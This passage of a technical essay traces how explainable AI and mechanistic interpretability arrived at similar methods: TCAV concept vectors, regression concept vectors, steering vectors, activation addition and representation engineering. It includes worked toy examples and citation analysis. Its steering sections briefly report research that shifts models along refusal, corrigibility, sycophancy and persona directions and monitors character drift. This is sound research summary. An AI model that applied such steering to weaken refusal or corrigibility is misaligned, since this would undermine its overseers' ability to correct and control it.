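# How explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability arrived at the same methods

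## The research communities and what counts as reinvention

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand why an AI system gave an output, often for users in medicine, engineering or auditing. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. The term also refers to the community, close to AI safety, that made it common. A third group, NLP (natural language processing) interpretability, is the older academic community that analyses language models and publishes mainly at computational linguistics venues. These groups have repeatedly ended up with nearly the same methods under different names. "Reinvention" describes some of these cases much better than others, because some researchers belonged to more than one group and some of the later papers cite the earlier ones.

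### A network small enough to compute by hand

Almost all the methods at issue operate on the same few objects, and a toy network is enough to show them. Suppose a network scores photographs of moles for a dermatologist. It takes in two numbers, the darkness *d* of the mole and the raggedness *r* of its border, and puts out one number, a suspicion score. Between input and output sits a *layer* of two neurons. Each neuron does what Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe for the neurons of a real image classifier: it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, and if the result is negative it puts out zero instead. Say that training has produced these weights:

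h₁ = max(0, d + r)  h₂ = max(0, r − d)  score = 2h₁ − h₂

For a mole with d = 1 and r = 2, the two neurons output 3 and 1, and the score is 5. The pair (3, 1) is the layer's *activation* for this photograph. We can plot it as a point on a plane with one axis per neuron, and that plane is the activation space. A large model's activation space has thousands of axes instead of two, but the geometry works the same way.

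A *direction* in activation space is an arrow on the sheet, or equivalently a fixed mixture of neurons. Suppose the activations for moles from patients over sixty lie, on average, one unit further along the first axis and two units further along the second than those for moles from younger patients. The arrow (1, 2) then stands for "older patient", although nobody gave the network any patient's age, and we can guess a new patient's age group from how far the activation lies along the arrow. A direction that stands for a human concept is called a *concept vector*.

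A *gradient* lists how fast the output changes as each of several numbers changes a little. Raising the darkness from 1 to 1.1 raises the score from 5 to 5.3, and raising the raggedness from 2 to 2.1 raises it to 5.1, so the gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, 1). A *saliency map* shows this gradient for a photograph by colouring each pixel according to how fast the output changes with it. One can also take the gradient with respect to the hidden layer, which gives (2, −1) here.

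Adding the age arrow to the activation moves the point from (3, 1) to (4, 3), and the score is 2 × 4 − 3, which is still 5. A simple classifier could read age from this layer, but moving along the age arrow doesn't change the output. Much of the technical disagreement in what follows is about this difference between what an observer can read from a network and what the network uses.

### Three communities and their readers

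*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey written from the XAI side, traces the field to companies and researchers who needed to explain and validate neural networks before anyone would trust them, above all in high-risk areas such as law and medicine. The typical reader of an XAI explanation therefore has to make a decision about one output or one product. This reader may be a clinician who has to accept or overrule a diagnosis, a developer checking that a model relies on the right part of its input, or, in fairness work, an auditor, a regulator or the person the system turned down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives mortgage lending as an example where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

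For all of these readers, the main tool has been *attribution*, a score for how much an input (or an internal part) contributed to an output, often computed from gradients. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list its uses as validating decisions, ensuring compliance, building trust and detecting bias. They also point out that it appeals to outsiders because they can use it without understanding the network's internal structure.

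XAI research has always been spread across journals and conferences in different fields. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score backwards through a network to the pixels, appeared in the general science journal *PLOS ONE* in 2015. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, came out at a data-mining conference in 2016. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings and build interpretable models instead. A demonstration of how to fool LIME appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2020. For their survey, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the medical database PubMed and two general databases. In one of the general databases, they found 4 works on "interpretable machine learning" for 2014 and 960 for 2024.

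NLP interpretability was instead aimed at other researchers. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), focused studies of linguistic structure inside neural models began to appear by 2016, mostly on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. These researchers wanted to know whether a network trained only to translate, or to predict the next word, had also learned grammar. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that test whether activations contain some piece of information. They also studied the geometry of word representations, mapped attention (the mechanism by which a language model weighs other words when it processes one), and looked for single neurons that track sentiment or syntax. Many of them struggled to find an audience until the first BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2018. In 2020, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability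 its own track at its main conference.

Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision at OpenAI and turned to language models in 2021, after several of its researchers had moved to Anthropic. Recruits often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many were drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk which a deeper understanding could reduce. They wrote mostly for each other and for the wider AI safety community. The early work appeared in the online journal *Distill* as a "thread" of short articles that anyone could discuss in an open Slack channel, and *Distill* told readers to treat the content as early-stage and exploratory. Until mid-2023, most other work circulated on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first academic conference papers under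 the mechanistic label to 2023, and the first dedicated workshop at a major machine learning conference, ICML, to 2024.

These habits distort any count of who did what. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications for 2024. They warn that such searches miss blog posts and the many researchers who do this kind of work without using the name.

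Accounts of the two language-model communities differ slightly on motives. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, describe the communities as united by the goal of AI safety. But Saphra and Wiegreffe credit both groups with curiosity and a sense of social responsibility, and attribute the worry about catastrophic risk to the mechanistic researchers. Their account seems more plausible, since a literature that grew out of questions about syntax had little need for that worry as a motive.

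For the history of ideas, what matters in separating "XAI" from "mechanistic interpretability" is whom the researchers trained with, what they read and where they sent their papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe also classify work by the people behind it. They assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, and to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL community. The two terms do not name separate sets of methods. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI that analyses a particular model after training, which is correct on their definition of XAI.

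### What "mechanistic" has meant

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Around 2018, the best-known interpretability method in computer vision was the saliency map, and many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, had lost faith in it (there were good experimental reasons, covered under random baselines). Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague remarked during a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit". By Olah's own account, the new name was meant to persuade such people that this work was different and worth a second look.

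*Zoom In*, which opened the Distill thread on 10 March 2020, proposes the analysis of *circuits*. It treats the features inside a network as directions in activation space, and the weights between those features as an algorithm that a person can read. Its standard example is a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. A saliency map would show which pixels made such a neuron respond to a particular photograph. Olah and colleagues instead looked at the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one. They found strong positive weights along the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. This means the later neuron is excited by short pieces of curve that run the same way as its own curve at each point. They then used this description to set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, and the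 replacements behaved much like the originals. Such a claim can be refuted, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first public use of the term "mechanistic interpretability" to the Distill thread, although the phrase does not appear in the text of *Zoom In*. The closest wording is in its contribution notes, which say that Olah had begun in 2018 to study "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". The name became established later, at Anthropic, along with a comparison to reverse engineering. In an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it.

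After that the term spread and loosened. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four things that people now mean by it:

- *Narrow technical*: research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, meaning intermediate steps that bring about all or part of the change from input to output.
- *Broad technical*: any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations and weights.
- *Narrow cultural*: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
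- *Broad cultural*: any interpretability research at all, especially on language models.

Sorting some typical pieces of work shows how far apart these are. *Induction heads*, the community's best-known early finding in language models, are pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", one head finds an earlier "A", another attends to what followed it, and the model predicts "B". A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

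| Piece of work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, from Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Replacing activations to test for a cause, by NLP researchers | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder from the mechanistic community, no causal test | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Probe for grammar, by NLP researchers, no causal test | no | yes | no | yes |
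| Saliency map for a radiologist | no | no | no | yes |

The cultural and technical definitions conflict in the middle rows. A reader who takes "mechanistic" in the narrow cultural sense will exclude an NLP paper that meets the strictest technical definition and include a paper that does not meet it. Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that accepts only a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude even induction heads.

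Common usage has gone the other way. Neel Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a guide that many newcomers learned from, defined the field as reverse engineering learned weights into algorithms that humans can understand. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how the team gave up that ambition in favour of work that it can test on concrete safety tasks with today's models. By July 2026, AI safety researchers were using "mechanistic interpretability" for any technique that looks at weights or activations to understand or predict behaviour, including linear probes, and were calling the original programme "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

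The most thorough recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers methods up to mid-2026 and uses both a strict and a broad definition of mechanistic analysis. Under the strict one, an analysis has to engage with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. By that test, the age arrow in the mole network is only a description until somebody adds it to the activation and looks at the score. The broad definition, which comes later, requires only an examination of internal computations in relation to behaviour, and the review covers probes at length because they supply targets for interventions. Barez, Wu and colleagues also write that scattered research communities have increasingly converged under the label "mechanistic", and they count work as far back as the 1980s as part of its history. Saphra and several other researchers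 from NLP interpretability are among the review's authors, which supports the claim of convergence.

Some researchers still defend strict definitions of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, would reserve the term for explanations of a model that are causal and falsifiable. Using the term broadly can mislead readers who compare old methods with new ones. An old technique can look like a product of the mechanistic community merely because that community now uses it.

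### Four relations and how to tell them apart

A later method that resembles an earlier one can relate to it in one of four ways, depending on whether the later authors knew the earlier work, acknowledged it, and changed anything of substance.

*Independent reinvention* means that the later authors developed the method without knowing it already existed. *Use without credit* means that they knew the earlier method, or took it from colleagues who did, and did not acknowledge it. *Renaming* means that they acknowledged the earlier work but kept its procedure and changed little more than the vocabulary. *Acknowledged extension* means that they cited the earlier work and added something important, such as a better way to compute the result or a use the original could not serve.

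Only the last two are easy to establish, since the evidence is in the paper. Independent reinvention and use without credit look the same to a reader, because in both cases the earlier work is missing from the references. The difference is whether the later researchers knew about that work, and blame in the public dispute over credit between NLP researchers and the mechanistic community depends mostly on this. When the evidence doesn't settle what they knew, it is fair to say only that the later paper lacks a citation.

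Every case requires comparing dates and citations. A method may appear in a talk or a blog post long before it appears in a paper, so the dates to compare are those of the first public versions. The ideas in *Zoom In*, for example, go back to work from 2018, and Olah presented them in a keynote in 2019. Citations need reading as well as counting, because a paper that discusses earlier work and explains how it differs acknowledges that work more fully than one that only names it in a string of ten others.

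Shared people are the strongest evidence that the two communities, usually described as separate, did not work independently. That 2019 keynote took place at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for AI explainability. *Zoom In* thanks Martin Wattenberg, among others, for comments, and he had co-written the 2018 paper that introduced concept activation vectors, one of the best-known XAI methods. These connections don't prove how any particular idea spread, but they do mean that a claim that researchers had never heard of an earlier method needs evidence.

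Names don't show whether two methods differ technically, so their procedures have to be compared side by side. Two methods may compute the same direction in activation space, one to describe a model and the other to change its output. In other cases, the later method may go further than the earlier one. For instance, NLP researchers had catalogued attention heads with predictable behaviour by 2019, and the work on induction heads then explained how two heads act together. The strength of the claim each method supports also matters. As Barez and colleagues point out, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

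A procedure fits in a few lines of code and spreads easily between research communities. The habits its first users developed, such as running a control experiment, a significance test or a trial with the doctors who were supposed to benefit, take longer to learn and are easier to skip. A later community can therefore have the right formula and still repeat mistakes that an earlier one already made.

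## Concept vectors: from medical image classifiers to steering language models

XAI researchers used concept vectors to measure how strongly an image classifier's answer depended on a concept, such as stripes or a sign of eye disease. Researchers working on language models added concept vectors to a model's activations to change what it wrote. Much of the XAI work builds on TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2018.

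### From example pictures to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes. TCAV takes five steps:

1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. The network needs no label for stripes, and in one test Kim and colleagues got by with 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.
2. The analyst runs both batches through the network and records the activations at one layer.
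3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the arrow at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped side, is the *concept activation vector* (CAV).
4. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes how fast the zebra output changes as the activation begins to move along the arrow. This rate is the *directional derivative*.
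5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the rate is positive.

Write *a* for the activation of a photograph *x*, *h* for the function that computes the zebra output from that activation, and *v* for the CAV, scaled to length one. Then:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photographs)

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a photograph with a derivative of 0.001 adds as much to the score as one with a derivative of 10.

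A linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two batches of pictures, even two random ones, so a CAV can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore train each CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected for a direction unrelated to the class, and tighten the threshold when testing more than one hypothesis. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, a CAV for "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test filtered it out. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" consistently mattered most.

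Other results showed that the networks had learned unintended associations. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "arms" mattered more than the other concepts for "dumbbell". An earlier visualization of the dumbbell class had shown an arm holding the weight, and TCAV quantified this association.

### The doctor and the crowd workers

The paper's experiment with human subjects tested saliency maps rather than TCAV. Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word printed on them, and varied how often the word was wrong. They tested the networks on photographs without words to see how much each one relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely tracked this reliance.

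Next, they showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the model. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment is a good reason to distrust saliency maps, but the workers never saw TCAV scores, so it leaves open whether people would understand TCAV any better.

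The medical study used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4. Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. At level 4, the signs that doctors rely on got high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one got a low score. At level 1, however, a type of aneurysm that points to a more severe grade also scored fairly high. This fitted a known fault of the network, which often graded mild cases as moderate.

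One doctor who was consulted about these results said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at level 1. TCAV had helped her find a plausible cause of the error but gave her no way to correct it, because it measures a model's dependence on a concept without changing the model.

### Concepts that come in degrees

Many medical concepts are quantities. Pathologists grading breast cancer look at the size and irregularity of cell nuclei. Sorting slides into "large nuclei" and "other" loses most of that information. To keep it, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller replaced TCAV's classifier with a linear regression in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2018). Each patch of tissue has an activation *a* and a measurement *c*, such as average nucleus area. The regression finds the vector *v* for which *v* · *a* comes closest to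 *c* across all patches, so *v* points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest.

They also replaced the score. For each patch in a test set they computed the same directional derivative as in TCAV, but they kept its size:

Br = R² × (μ ÷ σ)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, μ is the mean of the derivatives and σ is their standard deviation. Dividing the score by the largest absolute score among the concepts keeps Br between −1 and 1. If the derivatives average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the unscaled score is 2.4 when R² is 0.8 but 0.06 when R² is 0.02, even though the derivatives are equally consistent.

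The network classified patches of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients as tumour or non-tumour with 92% accuracy. Graziani and colleagues chose six measurements of nuclear size, shape and texture, following a grading system that pathologists use. A texture measure called "contrast" got a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, while another called "correlation" got 0.1 and −1. The two TCAV scores are 0.25 and 0.4 away from the neutral value of 0.5, which makes the concepts look almost equally important, but the Br scores differ by a factor of four in magnitude.

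The most instructive concept is "Euler", the number of separate pieces in a shape minus its number of holes. R² for this concept averaged almost zero and varied widely between runs, which suggests that the regression was returning random directions. The researchers ran t-tests over 30 repetitions, with a significance level of 0.01. They counted Euler as passing under TCAV, where its p-value was exactly at the threshold, but under Br it had p = 1.0. A measure of how elongated the nuclei are failed both tests, with p = 0.02 under TCAV and 0.30 under Br. TCAV's test checks whether scores differ from 0.5 on average, regardless of how well the vector captures the concept. Kim and colleagues reported the accuracy of their classifiers for each layer, but the TCAV score doesn't take it into account.

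### Measuring sensitivity and moving the activation

A directional derivative describes an infinitely small step, while steering takes a large one. The mole network is too simple to show the difference, because its score changes at a constant rate until one of its neurons switches off. Take instead a layer with two neurons, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and this output:

f = 2a₁ − a₂²

At the point (1, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is (2, −2). Let the concept vector be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The directional derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.4. Adding the whole vector moves the activation to (1.6, 1.8), where the output is 3.2 − 3.24 = −0.04. The output has therefore changed by −1.04, more than twice what the derivative suggests. For a step of *t* times the vector, the exact change is −0.4*t* − 0.64*t*²:

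| Step *t* | Change expected from the derivative | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.046 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.04 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −3.36 |
| −1 | +0.4 | −0.24 |

The last row matters most for controlling a model. Based on the derivative, we would expect subtracting the concept to raise the output, but adding or subtracting the whole vector lowers it.

The effect of adding the vector also depends on the starting point. At (1, 0.5) the derivative is +0.4, yet adding the vector changes the output by −0.24. If every picture in a class had that activation, the TCAV score would be the maximum of 1, and adding the concept would still lower the class output for all of them. Both results are correct because the derivative measures the network's local sensitivity, which can differ in sign from the effect of a particular intervention.

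### Steering language models

The doctor who wants to turn a concept down needs this kind of intervention. In language models, the term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze a small version of GPT-2 and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make the model produce a given sentence when added to its activations. The method worked almost perfectly in the middle layers and badly at the input and output ends. Each vector encoded a single sentence rather than a concept.

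The second stage produced a concept vector: the average steering vector of 100 positive restaurant and business reviews minus the average for 100 negative ones. This vector was used to reverse the sentiment of new sentences. Pushing "the taste is excellent!" towards the negative changed nothing at strengths of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 the model repeated the phrase "bitter taste", and at 2 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

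*Activation addition* does away with the search. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, run the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations *h*₊ and *h*₋ before a chosen layer. When the model later processes a user's text, they add the difference, multiplied by a strength *c*:

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

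Gains on standard benchmarks were smaller. For the language model OPT, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of clumsy text rose from 8.9 to 13.8. The paper also reports that working prompt pairs were found by trial and error, and it lists failures.

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, so *contrastive activation addition* averages over hundreds of pairs to cancel the unintended differences. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the final letter, A or B. The steering vector is a difference of means, computed by averaging the difference between the two prompts' activations at that letter over all pairs. The researchers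 add this vector at every position after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, using 50 held-out questions for each. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction or modification) was 0.57. Adding the vector raised it to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the baseline was 0.63, and the probability fell both when they added the vector (0.60) and when they subtracted it (0.56). This matches the pattern in the last row of the table above, although with 50 questions the smaller drop may be noise. They also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and found that large multipliers made the text worse.

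*Representation engineering* is a broader programme. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, divide it into "reading", which finds a direction for a concept, and "control", which uses that direction to change the model's behaviour. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps this division. To read a concept such as honesty, Zou and colleagues give the model a text and prompt it to state how much honesty the text contains. They then fit a linear model to the resulting activations, by default without labels. They applied this to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and estimates of risk. By making models more honest, they improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over a plain prompt.

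In *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the method for character traits. Given the name and description of a trait such as "evil", a language model writes test questions and opposing instructions. The vector is again the difference between the mean activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't. The researchers used these vectors to steer models, monitor changes in their character, and flag training data likely to cause such changes.

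### Common ancestors and missing citations

All of these methods turn contrasting examples into a direction, as TCAV does. Their references to TCAV are sparse:

| Steering work | Where the vector comes from | Does it cite TCAV? |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Gradient descent for each sentence, then averages | No |
| Turner and colleagues | One pair of prompts | No |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Hundreds of pairs of answers | Not in the discussion of related work |
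| Zou and colleagues | Prompts about the amount of a concept | Yes, in a list of four works on directions |

Zou and colleagues cite TCAV only briefly, in a list with other works. They present their approach as the counterpart of a school in neuroscience that explains cognition by activity across populations of neurons, and they write that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". But TCAV, which finds concepts in the joint activity of a whole layer, is a fairly close analogue, and so are the other works in the list.

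Adding a concept vector to change an output is older than TCAV, however, so steering is not TCAV under another name. Kim and colleagues credit earlier uses of concept directions in image generators and in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In word embeddings, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", and researchers had also isolated a gender direction by 2016. Kim and colleagues also mention a 2017 paper on generative models that used concept vectors in a similar way. Turner and colleagues credit the same two traditions, including work from 2016 that made generated faces smile by moving along a "smile" direction, and they acknowledge that activation addition extends this older practice. Kim and colleagues contributed the derivative, the score and the test, none of which the steering papers reinvented.

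Some of the same people were also involved. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who co-wrote the TCAV paper, co-wrote a 2023 paper on inference-time intervention, which shifts activations along a "truthful" direction. Turner and colleagues cite it as a similar method developed independently. Both the TCAV paper and the activation addition paper acknowledge Chris Olah. Some steering papers don't cite TCAV, but these connections don't show that the steering researchers took anything from it.

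More recent XAI papers do make the connection, but they sometimes oversimplify it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) describe language model steering as a use of CAVs and give the 2022 GPT-2 work as an example. But that work didn't train a classifier on concept examples or cite TCAV. The summary would lead readers to think the GPT-2 work grew out of TCAV, which the papers don't support.

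Medical imaging research has begun to draw on ideas from language model steering. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, add a CAV to the activations of an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs chest X-rays. Adding the vector for an enlarged heart makes the heart in the reconstructed X-ray larger, and subtracting it makes the heart smaller. They cite a language model steering method as a parallel.

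### When steering fails

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier tests and notes that a steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, and that some behaviours hardly respond at all. To find out why, Braun used contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality.

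Steering is more likely to work when the training pairs give differences that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose one pair gives the difference (1, 0) and another gives (0.8, 0.6). Their average has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If the second difference is (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the similarity drops to 0.45, and the average represents neither pair well. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences were more similar and when the positive and negative examples were more clearly separated along the vector. Both can be checked before steering. The proposed explanation is that some behaviours do not correspond to a single straight direction in the model, so a better estimate of the vector wouldn't help much.

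*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out another weakness of contrastive activation addition, which is that it ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. The same addition can therefore have different results on different prompts. For example, if a model refuses a request once its activation reaches 6 along the refusal direction, adding 3 causes a refusal when a prompt starts at 5, but not when it starts at 1.

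Changing the steering strength can also change a model's behaviour suddenly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) model steering as a shift in the logarithm of the odds that a language model assigns to a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. In their account, the size of the shift depends on the steering strength, and examples in the prompt add their own shifts. The probability of the behaviour is then an S-shaped function of the total, steepest in the middle.

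Suppose the log odds start at −4, which is a probability of 2%. Raising them by 2 gives 12%, another 2 gives 50%, and another 2 gives 88%. These equal increases in log odds add 10, 38 and 38 percentage points. Near the steep part of the curve, a small change in steering strength or a few more examples can change the language model's behaviour greatly. A test at low strength can therefore miss harmful or useful effects that a vector has at higher strength. Across five persona data sets, with up to 128 examples in the prompt, the S-curve model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out steering strengths. This strongly supports the S-curve, at least for yes-or-no questions about personas.

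### How much CAVs vary between runs

The older method also has reliability problems, and XAI researchers have only recently worked out the theory behind them. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how the CAV varies when an analyst repeats TCAV with new random examples. They proved, under mild assumptions, that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many cuts the variance to about a tenth. Experiments on images, tables, text, and combined image and text models were consistent with this.

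The TCAV score often did not stabilise in the same way. Its variance fell at first and then levelled off, however many random examples they added. They attribute this largely to inputs whose derivative is close to zero. A small change in the CAV can flip the sign of such a derivative, and the score counts only signs. An analyst can therefore get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. Averaging the scores of many runs reduces the problem, because the variance of the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs. Kim and colleagues were right to insist on repeated runs, although they had no theory of how many were enough.

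In the chest X-ray study, CAVs for the same condition varied widely. Maksudov and colleagues computed CAVs for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from batches of 250 X-rays with the condition and 250 without. Two CAVs from different batches of one data set had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27. Averaging several CAVs raised the similarity between the averages to 0.97. Even averaged CAVs had a similarity of only 0.41 when they came from two different data sets. This is far above the roughly zero expected for random vectors, but it means that a good part of each vector reflects its data set.

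More repetition cannot fix a badly chosen comparison group. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) stress that a CAV depends on the non-concept examples as well as the concept, and that analysts choose the non-concept examples rather arbitrarily. They also show that someone who manipulates the vector can push a class's TCAV score towards 0 or 1. Steering researchers avoid random comparison groups by writing matched pairs, but their vectors then depend on the wording. When Braun compared seven ways of phrasing the training prompts, the vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions, though they steered about equally well.

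### Which of TCAV's checks steering kept

The significance test did not carry over to activation addition. Turner and colleagues use t-tests to compare the toxicity and sentiment of the steered text with the results of rival methods. They don't test whether the direction is better than chance, and when a vector comes from one pair of prompts, there is no set of examples to resample. The nearest equivalent is in the GPT-2 study, where Subramani and colleagues searched for each sentence's vector from eight random starting points and found that the results clustered by sentence. They also found that the method reproduced gibberish less well than real sentences.

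Steering needs random controls somewhat less than TCAV does, because it changes the model and observes the result, whereas TCAV infers an effect from a derivative. Held-out questions, such as those Panickssery and colleagues used, also test whether a vector generalises. But adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will disturb the model. To show that the concept is responsible, researchers would have to compare its vector with many random vectors of the same length. TCAV's 500 retrainings served a similar purpose.

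Language model steering uses a weaker form of continuous concepts. The strength of a steering vector is adjustable, but the vector usually comes from a contrast between two extremes rather than from a measured quantity. The prompts that ask for the "amount" of a concept are closer to a scale. But Zou and colleagues use no labels by default, so they have no measurement like nucleus area to fit and can't use R² to check whether a direction tracks the concept.

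Automated judges have mostly replaced expert checks. GPT-4 rated the seven behaviours in Llama 2. For activation addition, GPT-3.5 judged whether the topic had changed, and two other automated tools scored toxicity and sentiment. There is no obvious expert on sycophancy comparable to a retina specialist, which partly explains the change. The checks in the medical papers were already limited. Kim and colleagues consulted one doctor, Graziani and colleagues compared their results with a written grading system, and Maksudov and colleagues measured how much their explanations overlapped with regions marked on the X-rays.

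## Estimating a concept's direction: classifier weights or difference of means

TCAV takes its concept vector from the weights of a classifier that separates two sets of examples. Contrastive activation addition instead subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other. Given the same examples, the two methods usually produce vectors that point in different directions. Researchers in brain imaging, XAI and language models have each given the same linear algebra explanation, that the weights that best detect a signal differ from the direction in which the signal moves the data.

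### The best detector points away from the concept

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that a ruler lying next to a mole adds (1, 0) to the activation. Brighter light has nothing to do with rulers, but it raises both neurons equally, so it moves the activation along (1, 1). Here are six photographs, taken at three light levels:

| Light | Without ruler | With ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
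| 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 4 | (4, 4) | (5, 4) |

The first neuron alone is a poor ruler detector. It outputs 0, 2 and 4 without a ruler and 1, 3 and 5 with one, and the best threshold gets four of the six photographs right. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the light and leaves 0 for every photograph without a ruler and 1 for every photograph with one. In general, a detector with weights (w₁, w₂) computes

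w₁ × ruler + (w₁ + w₂) × light

and the light drops out only if w₂ = −w₁. The best detector is therefore proportional to (1, −1), which lies 45 degrees away from the concept. The second neuron doesn't respond to rulers at all, but it gets as much weight as the first because it measures the light.

The direction (1, −1) works for detecting rulers, but it can mislead an analyst who treats it as the concept itself. Suppose the network's output is the value of the second neuron, which rulers never change. The directional derivative along (1, −1), scaled to length one, is −0.71 for every photograph, so TCAV would suggest that rulers lower the class's score. Steering the network along (1, −1) to add the ruler concept would also lower the second neuron's value.

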